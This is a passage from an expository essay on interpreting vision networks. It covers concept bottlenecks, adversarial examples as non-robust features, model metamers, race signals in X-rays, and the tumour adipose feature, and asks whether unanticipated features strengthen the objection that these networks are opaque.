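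*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether synthetic pictures might also have the advantage of showing people what causes a neuron to respond. People chose which of two altered versions of an image would activate a neuron more. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, the synthetic pictures again helped, but no more than ordinary photographs did.

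### Allowing a network only named concepts

Instead of describing an existing network, engineers can build one that has to use their vocabulary. Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Such a model first turns an image into scores for named concepts, such as "striped breast" or "hooked bill", and then calculates each category's score as a weighted sum:

score(category) = Σ_i w_i · c_i

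c_i is the score for concept *i*. If the model confuses two birds, a person can see which concept scores led to the error and correct them. The method is similar to the attribute classifiers of 2009, except that a deep network now computes the scores.

The original design needed people to label every concept in the training images. Later versions have a language model propose concepts for each category and use CLIP to score them. *Discover-then-Name* reverses the order, and uses the SAE directions that Rao and colleagues had found and named as the bottleneck. They compared their method with three from 2023, called LF-CBM, LaBo and CDM, on two versions of CLIP. The top row shows an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP outputs, with no concepts:

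| Method | ImageNet accuracy, CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy, CLIP ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 73.3% | 80.2% |
| LF-CBM | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | 78.9% |
| CDM | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| *Discover-then-Name* | 72.9% | 79.5% |

The accuracy lost to the bottleneck fell from almost six percentage points to less than one. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the loss disappeared. If the names described everything that passed through the bottleneck, this would mean that people could put nearly all the information behind these decisions into words.

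But the concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two species both have striped breasts, and the network gives one a score of 0.9 for "striped breast" and the other 0.7. The classifier can use that difference to tell them apart, although a person would answer "yes" for both. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove much of this information, but patterns of errors across many concepts could still carry some.

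With enough concepts, a linear classifier can recover everything that the bottleneck was supposed to filter out, whatever the words mean. Take an image output with two numbers, a_1 and a_2, and two irrelevant words whose scores are

banjo = 0.6a_1 + 0.8a_2

gravel = 0.8a_1 − 0.6a_2

If a_1 separates dogs from cats, the classifier can recover it exactly as 0.6 × banjo + 0.8 × gravel. The classifier would then be as accurate as one without a bottleneck, and its explanation of a dog would be "banjo and gravel". The same holds in higher dimensions whenever there are as many independent words as dimensions. This is harder when the classifier may use only a limited number of concepts.

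Roth and colleagues reported in 2023 that random words and strings of characters helped CLIP classify images about as much as descriptions from a language model did. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, CLIP ResNet-50 reached 59.6% on ImageNet both with and without DCLIP, a method that adds language-model descriptions to the category names. Rao and colleagues cite Roth's work among the reasons to doubt that a bottleneck's explanations are faithful.

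The accuracy of *Discover-then-Name* is not evidence that its names are correct either. The directions were named after the SAE was trained, and the classifier uses only their activations, so shuffling the names would leave the accuracy at 72.9%. High accuracy shows that the bottleneck loses little information, but researchers need a separate test of whether the names describe the information it keeps.

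Rao and colleagues ran one such test on Waterbirds, a dataset built to mislead classifiers. In the training images, land birds always appear on land and waterbirds on water, while the test images mix birds and backgrounds. The team trained a bottleneck with five concepts per category, then kept only the concepts whose names concerned birds. If the names were meaningless, choosing concepts by name should not have helped consistently. Overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. When the team removed the bird concepts instead, overall accuracy fell to 60.8%. The names were therefore good enough for a person to predict the effect of an intervention.

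They were not complete, however. With only bird concepts left, the classifier still recognised 91.4% of waterbirds on water, 20 points more than on land. This is probably because some directions with bird names also respond to the background, though waterbirds may just be harder to make out against trees. Such a response to the background would be ordinary leakage, since people can easily see and describe water behind a bird.

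## Do networks use signals that people cannot see, and can people learn them?

People can easily name a feature if they can see what it responds to, such as the water behind a bird. If a network relies on a signal they cannot see, a name does little to help them check its decisions. The best evidence that networks use such signals comes from adversarial examples. These are images that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer.

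Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of the alterations in adversarial examples change patterns that help to classify normal photographs but that people cannot see. Researchers had previously mostly treated adversarial examples as faults in the network.

### A training set with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two categories, written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

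average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the most damaging small change δ to every image:

average of min_δ [y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust.

An invented example shows how such a feature could be both reliable and invisible. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, each stored as 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose that half of these numbers are on average one level higher for cats than for dogs, that the other half are one level lower, and that each number varies independently between pictures with a standard deviation of 20. Nobody would see a difference of one level. But if a network adds up the first half and subtracts the second, the totals for a typical cat and a typical dog differ by 3,072, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 1,100. The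 network would be right about 92% of the time, although that figure is unrealistic because real pixels are not independent. An attacker could turn a typical cat's total into a typical dog's by changing each number by one level.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the team took an ordinary trained network C and altered each training image towards a target category *t*:

x_adv = the image within a small distance ε of x that minimises L_C(x′, t)

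L_C is the network's error when *t* counts as the right answer. They then labelled the altered image *t*, so a picture that looks like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

In one version they chose the targets at random, so what a person could see in a picture was almost no help in predicting its label. In the other, every category had a fixed target, so all the dog pictures might be labeled "frog". A network that learned from these pictures what dogs look like would call normal dogs "frog" and fail the test.

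| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target result is lower but more convincing, because the new network apparently had to learn something from the alterations that also helps with normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The same kind of alteration most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images, which suggests that different networks rely on similar non-robust features.

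### Features or faults?

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies that the journal *Distill* published in August 2019, Gabriel Goh suspected that some visible evidence had leaked into the random-target images. Altering an image towards "cat" might add a faint version of something people would recognise if it were stronger. Goh (2019) tested this by training a simple classifier on ten features that he could prove were robust. After training on the random-target images, it classified 23.5% of normal images correctly, so leakage explains part of that result. After training on the fixed-target images, it classified only 6.8% correctly (below chance), so leakage does not explain the fixed-target result.

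Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the alterations are not needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered images, labeled with the first network's wrong answers, still classified 49.7% of the test images correctly. On this view, the labels pass on what the first network had learned.

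Ilyas and colleagues replied that a network's mistakes can also reflect real features. If a network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the association from that label. But people can easily see a green background, so Wallace's experiment shows that a network can learn from wrong-looking labels without any invisible features. The evidence for invisible features therefore has to come from the fixed-target images.

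The most informative reply was Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). Nakkiran altered images to fool one network but not ten others trained from different starting weights. These alterations fooled a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary ones. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment, a network trained on images with ordinary alterations reached 33.2% accuracy on normal images, while one trained on the new kind reached 2.8%. Some adversarial examples therefore come from faults of a single network, and another network learns nothing useful from them. The result also weakens Wallace's explanation, because both sets of labels matched the first network's mistakes but the second network learned much from only one set. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the result and said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come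 from useful features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. They also measured how common each kind of adversarial example is by checking how much an alteration changed the answers of four other networks trained in the same way. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3 levels out of 255, about 40% of successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. That share fell to 0.2% when the limit was 8 levels, which suggests that these larger but still small alterations almost always work through something the networks have in common.

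Researchers disagree about whether to call that shared signal a feature. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one set of CIFAR-10 images from robust features and another from non-robust ones, then trained networks on each in four ways, three of which did not use labels. With the least favourable method, networks trained on the robust images reached 79% of the accuracy of those trained on normal images, while networks trained on the non-robust images reached only 31%. The team concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This conclusion matters more to someone hoping to learn about cats from these features than to someone checking a network trained with labels, which may rely on the shortcuts anyway.

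A newer explanation involves superposition, in which a layer stores features as overlapping directions. An attacker can then activate a target feature by slightly raising many features that overlap with it. If 40 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.5, they add 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1 to the target's reading, as much as if the target were fully present. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small artificial networks became easier to attack as superposition increased. They also found that adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples with their correct labels, reduced superposition. In a real network, ResNet18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, and they had to estimate superposition indirectly from how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations.

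If they are right, an alteration towards "cat" could consist of many faint changes to unrelated features, with no hidden sign of a cat. People might easily see each of those features at normal strength. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tried to connect this account with the one from 2019. In an artificial network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed exactly the weak ones. But Elimadi had made the weak features 30 times weaker than the strong ones, so an attack could easily overwhelm them and the network lost little by dropping them. Both papers describe the cause of adversarial examples as unsettled.

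Networks can learn to classify normal photographs from alterations that people cannot see, and this finding has held up. It is less clear why people cannot see the alterations. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that human eyesight may not be sharp enough, or that people may be unable to grasp patterns spread across a whole image. If the limit is eyesight, a tool that amplified the signal could make it visible, much as the inverted HOG pictures revealed a wall and a chair in a dark room. Amplification might not help if people cannot grasp the pattern. Nobody has yet described the non-robust features of a cat in words, but that does not mean they cannot be described.

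### Images that networks classify and people cannot

An adversarial example shows a network responding to a difference that people miss. Researchers can also look for pairs of images that a network treats as the same but people see as completely different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call these model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The name comes from metamers, which are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that people cannot tell apart.

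To make a metamer, they recorded the activations *g(x)* that a photograph produced in one layer. They then started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to minimise

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(x)‖

When the activations match closely, every later layer receives almost the same input, so the network gives the same answer for both images. The method resembles feature visualization, except that it matches the activations of a whole layer instead of raising the activation of one neuron.

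People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Across ten vision networks, they did well with metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell towards chance, about 6%, for those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with networks trained on altered images to rely less on texture. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, while random changes of the same size during training did not. Even with adversarial training, people recognised metamers from late layers less well than ordinary photographs.

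Metamers are weaker evidence than they may seem that networks use signals people cannot see. A layer that stored only the sum of two brightness values would treat (3, 4) and (7, 0) as identical, because both add up to 7. That layer would have lost information that people use without detecting anything that people miss. Feather and colleagues also found that when people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks generally could not either. Much of the mismatch between networks and people therefore comes from peculiarities of each network rather than from a way of seeing that networks share and people lack.

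### Recorded race in X-rays

Adversarial examples and metamers are artificial, but medical imaging provides a case with ordinary pictures. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks that could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The paper treats race as a social category, not a biological one.

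The team measured accuracy with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to a randomly chosen patient outside it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Networks trained on chest X-rays from one source also worked well on X-rays from other sources.

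None of the obvious explanations accounted for this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together reached only 0.65. Training on data in which diseases were equally distributed did weaken the signal considerably, to an AUC of 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the diagnosis labels alone suggest.

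Gichoya and colleagues then degraded the chest X-rays to find out where the signal was:

| Change to the X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or higher | above 0.95 |
| Resolution of 4 × 4 pixels | still better than chance |
| Brightest areas clipped, to remove information about bone density | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Added noise | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64 to 0.72 |

In most cases, the networks were almost as accurate with a ninth of the picture as with the whole. Accuracy also stayed high on images filtered to keep only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

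Several weak cues, spread over the picture and over coarse and fine detail, would explain these results at least as well as one hidden mark of race that survives every kind of damage to the image. The team trained networks on the filtered images, so each network could have found a different cue. A picture of 4 × 4 pixels has only 16 brightness values and no fine detail, while the filtered images contain little except fine detail.

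A later study of heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, found that networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but predicted race less well and generalised poorly. Its experiments suggested that the networks inferred race mostly by predicting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large patient populations. This may not hold for X-rays, where predictions of race did carry over between hospitals. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the signal need not be visual.

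Radiologists did not anticipate the X-ray signal, and nobody has yet described it. People probably cannot see it, but the main evidence is that experts do not believe they can. Gichoya and colleagues did not report testing whether radiologists could learn to see it by practising on labelled X-rays with feedback. Such a test would be worthwhile because people need training to see many things in X-rays.

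### A feature that pathologists learned to see

In cancer research, a network has led researchers to a feature that people could then learn to recognise. Wulczyn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict patients' survival time from routine microscope slides of their tumours. They then used clustering, which groups similar items automatically, to find which kinds of tissue the network associated with high risk. The cluster with the highest risk score showed tumour cells with fat and was easy to recognise by eye. The researchers named it the tumour adipose feature (TAF).

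They were not certain why the cluster mattered. Fat in the bowel wall might itself be a sign of risk, perhaps through obesity or inflammatory bowel disease. Fat cells might also help the cancer, as researchers have proposed for other types of tumour. The cluster also resembles the irregular edge of a tumour spreading into nearby tissue, so it may be a known pattern seen in a new way.

The same year, another group described almost the same feature without using a network. They called it SARIFA, short for Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas. According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, a colorectal tumour is positive if at least five tumour cells touch fat cells, with no collagen or inflamed tissue between them. The threshold is five because pathologists already call clusters of up to four cells "tumour budding". Anyone with a microscope and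 a routine slide can apply the rule at practically no extra cost.

The SARIFA paper also reports that a later study with pathologists showed that people can learn to identify TAF. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), with Wulczyn as a co-author, brought the two lines of research together in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*. A meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, describes the overlap between TAF and the human-defined feature as substantial and reports that patients with widespread TAF had a higher risk than those with only a little. All the SARIFA studies it covers were retrospective. Wulczyn and colleagues warn that differences in treatment could have affected their results.

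TAF was therefore unanticipated only briefly, and people can both see and describe it. The network contributed by picking it out from everything else on the slides. Once pathologists can identify TAF themselves, they can test without the network whether it predicts survival.

The name may still not cover everything in the cluster. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* describes a related cluster of fat, inflammatory cells and occasional tumour cells, the one most strongly associated with the cancer's spread to lymph nodes. The paper notes that such clusters can mix several features, so there may be no precise definition that fits every patch. Pathologists who learn "tumour cells touching fat" have learned a useful concept, but it may not be exactly what the network measured.

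### Do machine concepts need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should deliberately create new words for what machines have learned. They draw two overlapping circles, H for the concepts people have and M for the concepts machines have. People would have to learn the concepts in M that lie outside H. Hewitt and colleagues expect even the shared concepts to differ in detail. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" in a language network. Hewitt and colleagues would write its concept as sentiment_M, to remind people that it probably differs from human sentiment. The familiar label alone could mislead them, as with CLIP's Africa neuron.

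Hewitt and colleagues consider four opposing views. One is that machines will come to share human concepts as they grow. The researchers reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that machines which surpass people will have concepts people lack. Another view is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always replace a missing word. They accept that this may be possible but point out that long descriptions are hard to reuse. For example, without the word "house", nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

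The other two views favour more exact explanations. Some researchers want a complete map of a network's features and circuits. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that this is practical for large networks, and note that a complete wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system has not been enough to explain the worm. Other researchers hold that the ideal explanation leaves out no detail. Hewitt and colleagues reply that nobody would explain a network atom by atom, so every useful explanation leaves out some detail.

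They concede a good deal in their answer about existing words. If a concept can be described at length in existing words, a new word for it is a convenience, though sometimes a valuable one. "High-low frequency detector" saves a sentence each time it is used, and "tumour adipose feature" gives pathologists something to look for and count. The appeal to adversarial examples fits the argument less well, because naming the pattern that makes a network classify a dog as a cat would still not let people see it in a photograph.

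Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on the language model Gemma. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. To teach Gemma a human concept, they trained a word for "varied", which made its guesses much more diverse. To learn a concept from Gemma, they trained a word for answers that Gemma itself rates highly. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers it produced when asked to be "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when asked for the reverse. The word changes what Gemma writes, but people still have to work out from the answers what Gemma counts as good.

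Chess provides better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. All four had won world championship titles, so they were probably the people most likely to succeed. They also had an advantage over radiologists, because they could see all the pieces and had to learn only which arrangements mattered, much as pathologists learned to notice tumour cells touching fat. Researchers would have to isolate the signal in X-rays and make it visible before they could teach it to radiologists, and Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate it.

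## Do unanticipated features strengthen the opacity objection?

Radiologists who cannot see the signal a network has found in an X-ray are poorly placed to judge whether the network should use it. The sceptics of learned features feared something similar, and we can write their worry as an argument:

1. To check a system by its explanations, people must be able to state its grounds in terms they have.
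2. Vision networks rely on some features for which people have no terms.
3. Therefore people cannot check some of the grounds of vision networks in this way.

The conclusion follows only if "terms" means the same thing throughout the argument. If it means entries on a list written before training, vision networks certainly rely on features missing from such lists, but a checker does not need the list, because a sentence written afterwards works just as well. If it means any description people can give or learn, checking by explanation does seem to require terms, but many features that were on nobody's list are easy to describe. Being unanticipated is therefore not enough to make a feature uncheckable.

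The requirement itself is easy to defend. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to an input that would have reversed the decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a loan applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. An adversarial example also gives a small change that reverses a decision. In both cases, a program can look for the change by solving

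minimise ‖x′ − x‖ such that f(x′) = the other answer

where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and f is the system. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, ask why only one of these seems to explain anything when the two are formally equivalent. They trace the difference to what the change means. An applicant knows what it is to owe $1,000 less, while a list of tiny adjustments to thousands of pixels means nothing to anyone.

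The sociologist Jenna Burrell describes a related gap in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). Some algorithms are opaque because companies keep them secret, or because many people lack the training to read code. Burrell argues that machine learning would remain opaque even to an expert with full access, because it optimises over many dimensions at once, and human reasoning does not work at that scale or in that style. This mismatch does not depend on unfamiliar features, since a person also could not follow a sum of ten thousand familiar measurements, each with its own weight.

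### Which features leave a checker without terms?

A checker needs a description of the feature and some way to tell whether it applies to a given picture. The main cases differ on both points:

| Feature | In the designed vocabulary? | Description | Can people see when it applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-low frequency detector | no | a phrase | yes |
| Multimodal neuron | no | a list of things with names | mostly |
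| "Elsewhere" feature | no | a sentence | yes |
| HOG's edges in a dark photograph | yes | an exact formula | not without a tool |
| Signal for recorded race in X-rays | no | none so far | apparently not |

The first three features count against the claim that people have no terms for such features. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, new human concepts keep appearing. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago, and the contrast between high and low frequencies had become one by the time someone first explained it to a colleague.

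People can also have a concept without a word for it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, where English has only "blue". English speakers can still see the difference and describe it in two words.

A word is less useful without a concept behind it. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, invent the word "gloobish" for whatever an AI system picks out when its red light flashes. If that is all the word means, anyone can use it, but using it conveys no more than pointing at the light would. An entry number in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is the same kind of term. To understand the system, people would have to acquire the concept behind the word.

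In their earlier book, *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever used theories of human meaning to ask whether people and AI systems can share concepts. In the later paper, they consider systems whose contents match nothing in human language. They imagine a program that investigates why lifespans are falling in a town. It picks out some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a weather system, which share a factor that fits no human category. Even then, people might learn the category from examples or find a concept of their own that comes close enough. Pathologists learned the tumour adipose feature in much the same way. Cappelen and Dever call their discussion exploratory, and they argue only that AI systems could have alien contents, without claiming that any vision network does.

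Signals that people cannot see fit the objection best, but people can sometimes describe what they cannot see. The philosopher Cameron Buckner gives an example from nature in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020). Many animals have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three. A bird's feathers may therefore look striking to a potential mate and dull to a person. A biologist could still measure the reflected light and describe the contrast exactly in numbers.

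The limits of human sight are not sharp, either. Buckner reports that Elsayed and colleagues made altered images that fooled people who saw them only briefly. Zhou and Firestone showed people a range of adversarial images and asked which labels a computer would give them. People guessed correctly well above chance, so they can detect something in at least some of these images.

Buckner's main point is that a useful but inscrutable pattern need be neither random noise nor a real property of the things in the picture. It may be an artefact, a systematic pattern that arises from the way an instrument interacts with the world, like lens flare in a photograph. His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. A sum of smooth waves can approximate a signal that jumps from −1 to 1:

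(4/π) × (sin x + ⅓ sin 3x + ⅕ sin 5x + …)

Close to the jump, a sum of many waves overshoots, reaching about 1.18 instead of 1. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but its value there is wrong. Someone analysing a heart signal could use it to help time the beats, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could be a serious mistake. A checker would need to know where such a pattern comes from to judge whether a network should rely on it, and couldn't learn that from a good name for the pattern.

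Freiesleben concludes, partly from adversarial examples, that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. But his non-human concepts include useful features that people merely do not use. For example, to tell sweaters from shoes, people might use the overall shape, the pleats or the laces, while a network might use a texture typical of sweaters. People could presumably describe that texture and learn to look for it. Freiesleben leaves open whether they could understand every non-human concept.

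Pierucci and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect features that nobody can describe. They write about language models but say that the problem applies to learned representations in general. They define a property of a layer as any set of its possible states. A layer with N states has 2^N properties, far too many for all of them to have short descriptions. Twenty neurons that can only be on or off have about a million states. A typical property of those neurons would take about 220,000 characters to specify in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, roughly the length of a short novel.

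This argument shows only that such properties exist in principle. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most are arbitrary sets of states that need not play any role in the network. Only experiments can show whether a trained network uses any property that people cannot describe.

### What an audit with a fixed list misses

The objection is stronger without the claim that people lack terms for these features. An auditor may know every word needed to describe a feature and still not think to look for it. Rudin cites a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's body. Anyone can read that word, but an auditor whose list covered lungs, hearts and ribs would have had no reason to test for it, just as an auditor with a list of animals would have had no reason to write "$$$" on a picture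 of a dog.

Methods that start from labelled examples have the same blind spot. One of the best known is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. A researcher collects some images that show a concept and others that do not, then trains a simple classifier to separate their activations. The classifier's weights give a direction *v*. The researcher then measures how much a small step ε along that direction changes the network's score for a category:

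effect = [f(a + εv) − f(a)] / ε

Here *a* is an activation and f(a) is the resulting score. As Freiesleben points out, researchers can't use this method to search for a concept that nobody can illustrate.

The method can also attach a familiar name to the wrong concept. If basketballs are the only orange things in the examples, the direction labelled "basketball" may stand for "orange". An auditor who trusted the label would expect the network to recognise a blue basketball and would not expect it to mistake an orange for a basketball. Cappelen and Dever make a similar point about outputs. When a system prints "Lucie is high risk", those words do not necessarily mean what they would mean if a person wrote them.

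Pierucci and colleagues argue that this way of searching could explain why researchers keep finding familiar concepts. They compare the situation to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has detected aliens in so large a universe. Researchers look for concepts they can name, and tend to judge even unsupervised methods by whether people can label the results. Finding familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence about what else a network contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, agrees that the search for important concepts outside human categories "remains underexplored".

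Dictionary learning needs no labels, so it avoids part of this problem. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that it still relies on human theoretical assumptions about what a feature is. The method may therefore miss features that do not fit those assumptions.

An auditor also cannot prove that a list is complete by showing that its features reproduce nearly all of a layer's activity. Take a layer with two independent numbers: a_1, with a standard deviation of 10, and a_2, with a standard deviation of 1. A list that covers only a_1 accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the variation. Now suppose that the decision depends on

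score = 0.1a_1 + 3a_2

The listed feature contributes 1 unit of variance to the score and the unlisted one contributes 9. So 90% of the variation in the score comes from the 1% of the activity that the auditor left out. The auditor could catch this by measuring variation in the score instead of activity, but only for the images used in the audit. A feature that responds to something rare, such as a string of dollar signs, might never become active on those images.

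Unanticipated features are direct evidence for this version of the objection. Researchers who looked closely at InceptionV1, CLIP and DINOv2 found features in each that a list written beforehand would probably have left out, and it is reasonable to expect more. However, a complete list would not be enough to make a system safe. HOG's designers knew all of its features but did not foresee the car in the water.

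### How far do the replies go?

One reply is that researchers found these features and explained them, usually in ordinary words, which shows that an unexpected feature need not remain a mystery. But researchers tend to publish the features they manage to explain, so the successes are a biased sample. Broader surveys, such as those by Goh and colleagues and by Mahner and colleagues, also found features that people could not interpret.

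Some concepts may also be too far from anything people already know. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that learners can acquire, with help, what lies just beyond their present ability. Hewitt and colleagues borrow this idea and suggest that new words work best for concepts within that range. Their example of a concept that people have not yet reached comes from a 2016 game of Go that the program AlphaGo won against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move surprised experts. In 2025, Hewitt and colleagues wrote that the general concept behind the move was still not understood, even though experts could see every stone on the board.

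Another reply is that a feature found in several networks, and in some form in mice, is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Buckner recommends a test of this kind, which sociologists call triangulation. If several very different methods find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. But it is hard to know which differences matter. Networks with different architectures could still share an artefact if they all learned from photographs taken through camera lenses.

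Recurrence also does not guarantee that people can understand a feature. Pierucci and colleagues note that two separately trained systems could arrive at the same distinction and people might still have no adequate description of it. The signals behind adversarial examples come close to being such a case. But the most widely shared dimensions in Mahner and colleagues' study were also the easiest to interpret, so recurrence is still a reason for optimism that people can understand a feature.

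The most common reply is that human experts also act on cues they cannot state, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. Most people can recognise a friend's face but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend in a crowd. An experienced doctor may sense that something is wrong with a patient before working out what it is. When experts do give reasons, they may be explaining a judgement they have already made. Hewitt and colleagues, setting out a view they go on to oppose, mention that people accept such explanations from one another without being able to check them.

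This comparison defeats the demand that a system state all its grounds before anyone relies on it, because no human expert could do that. It does not show that networks deserve the same trust. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between believing a prediction because of the reasons behind it and believing it because its source has usually been right. People trust tacit skill mostly for the second reason, and that trust is safe only when new cases resemble the old ones.

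People have some idea of when a human expert's record will stop being a good guide, such as when the expert is tired or faces a rare disease, because they share the expert's senses and much of the expert's general knowledge. They have much less basis for judging this with networks. According to Freiesleben, adversarial examples show that networks often fail to learn which features should take priority. A panda's shape, for example, should outweigh a patch of texture typical of gibbons. Scale matters too, because a thousand hospitals that use the same network will all repeat its mistakes, whereas radiologists' mistakes vary.

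### Can designers avoid features they cannot read?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop trying to explain opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. An explanation produced afterwards must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, nobody knows in advance which 10% of cases it gets wrong. An explanation may also be too vague to help. In one of Rudin's examples, heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" highlight almost the same parts of a picture of a dog.

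She also doubts that people need opaque models to find hidden patterns. If a pattern improves an opaque model's predictions, a readable model might find it too. The tumour adipose feature partly supports her view, because another group described almost the same feature without using a network.

Her more general argument concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

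R = {f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε}

where ε is a small allowance. If the data leave room for many different accurate models, the set is large and probably includes one that people can read. On data from a Florida county, three simple rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. Rudin therefore suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

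Court records come with meaningful columns, such as age. Images come as pixels, and Rudin accepts that it is much harder to say what a readable vision model would be. Her main example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs:

score(species) = Σ_j w_j × (similarity of the closest part to prototype j)

The network might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles one prototype and its throat another. The network computes its answer from these comparisons rather than producing them afterwards as an explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

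But the network also learns how to measure similarity. It might count two bird heads as similar because of their shape or because of a faint texture that nobody notices, and the explanation would look the same either way. This resembles leakage in concept bottleneck models. Rudin's design shows much more clearly how the evidence adds up, but the similarity measure may still depend on unanticipated features.

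### Which complaints gain, and which lose?

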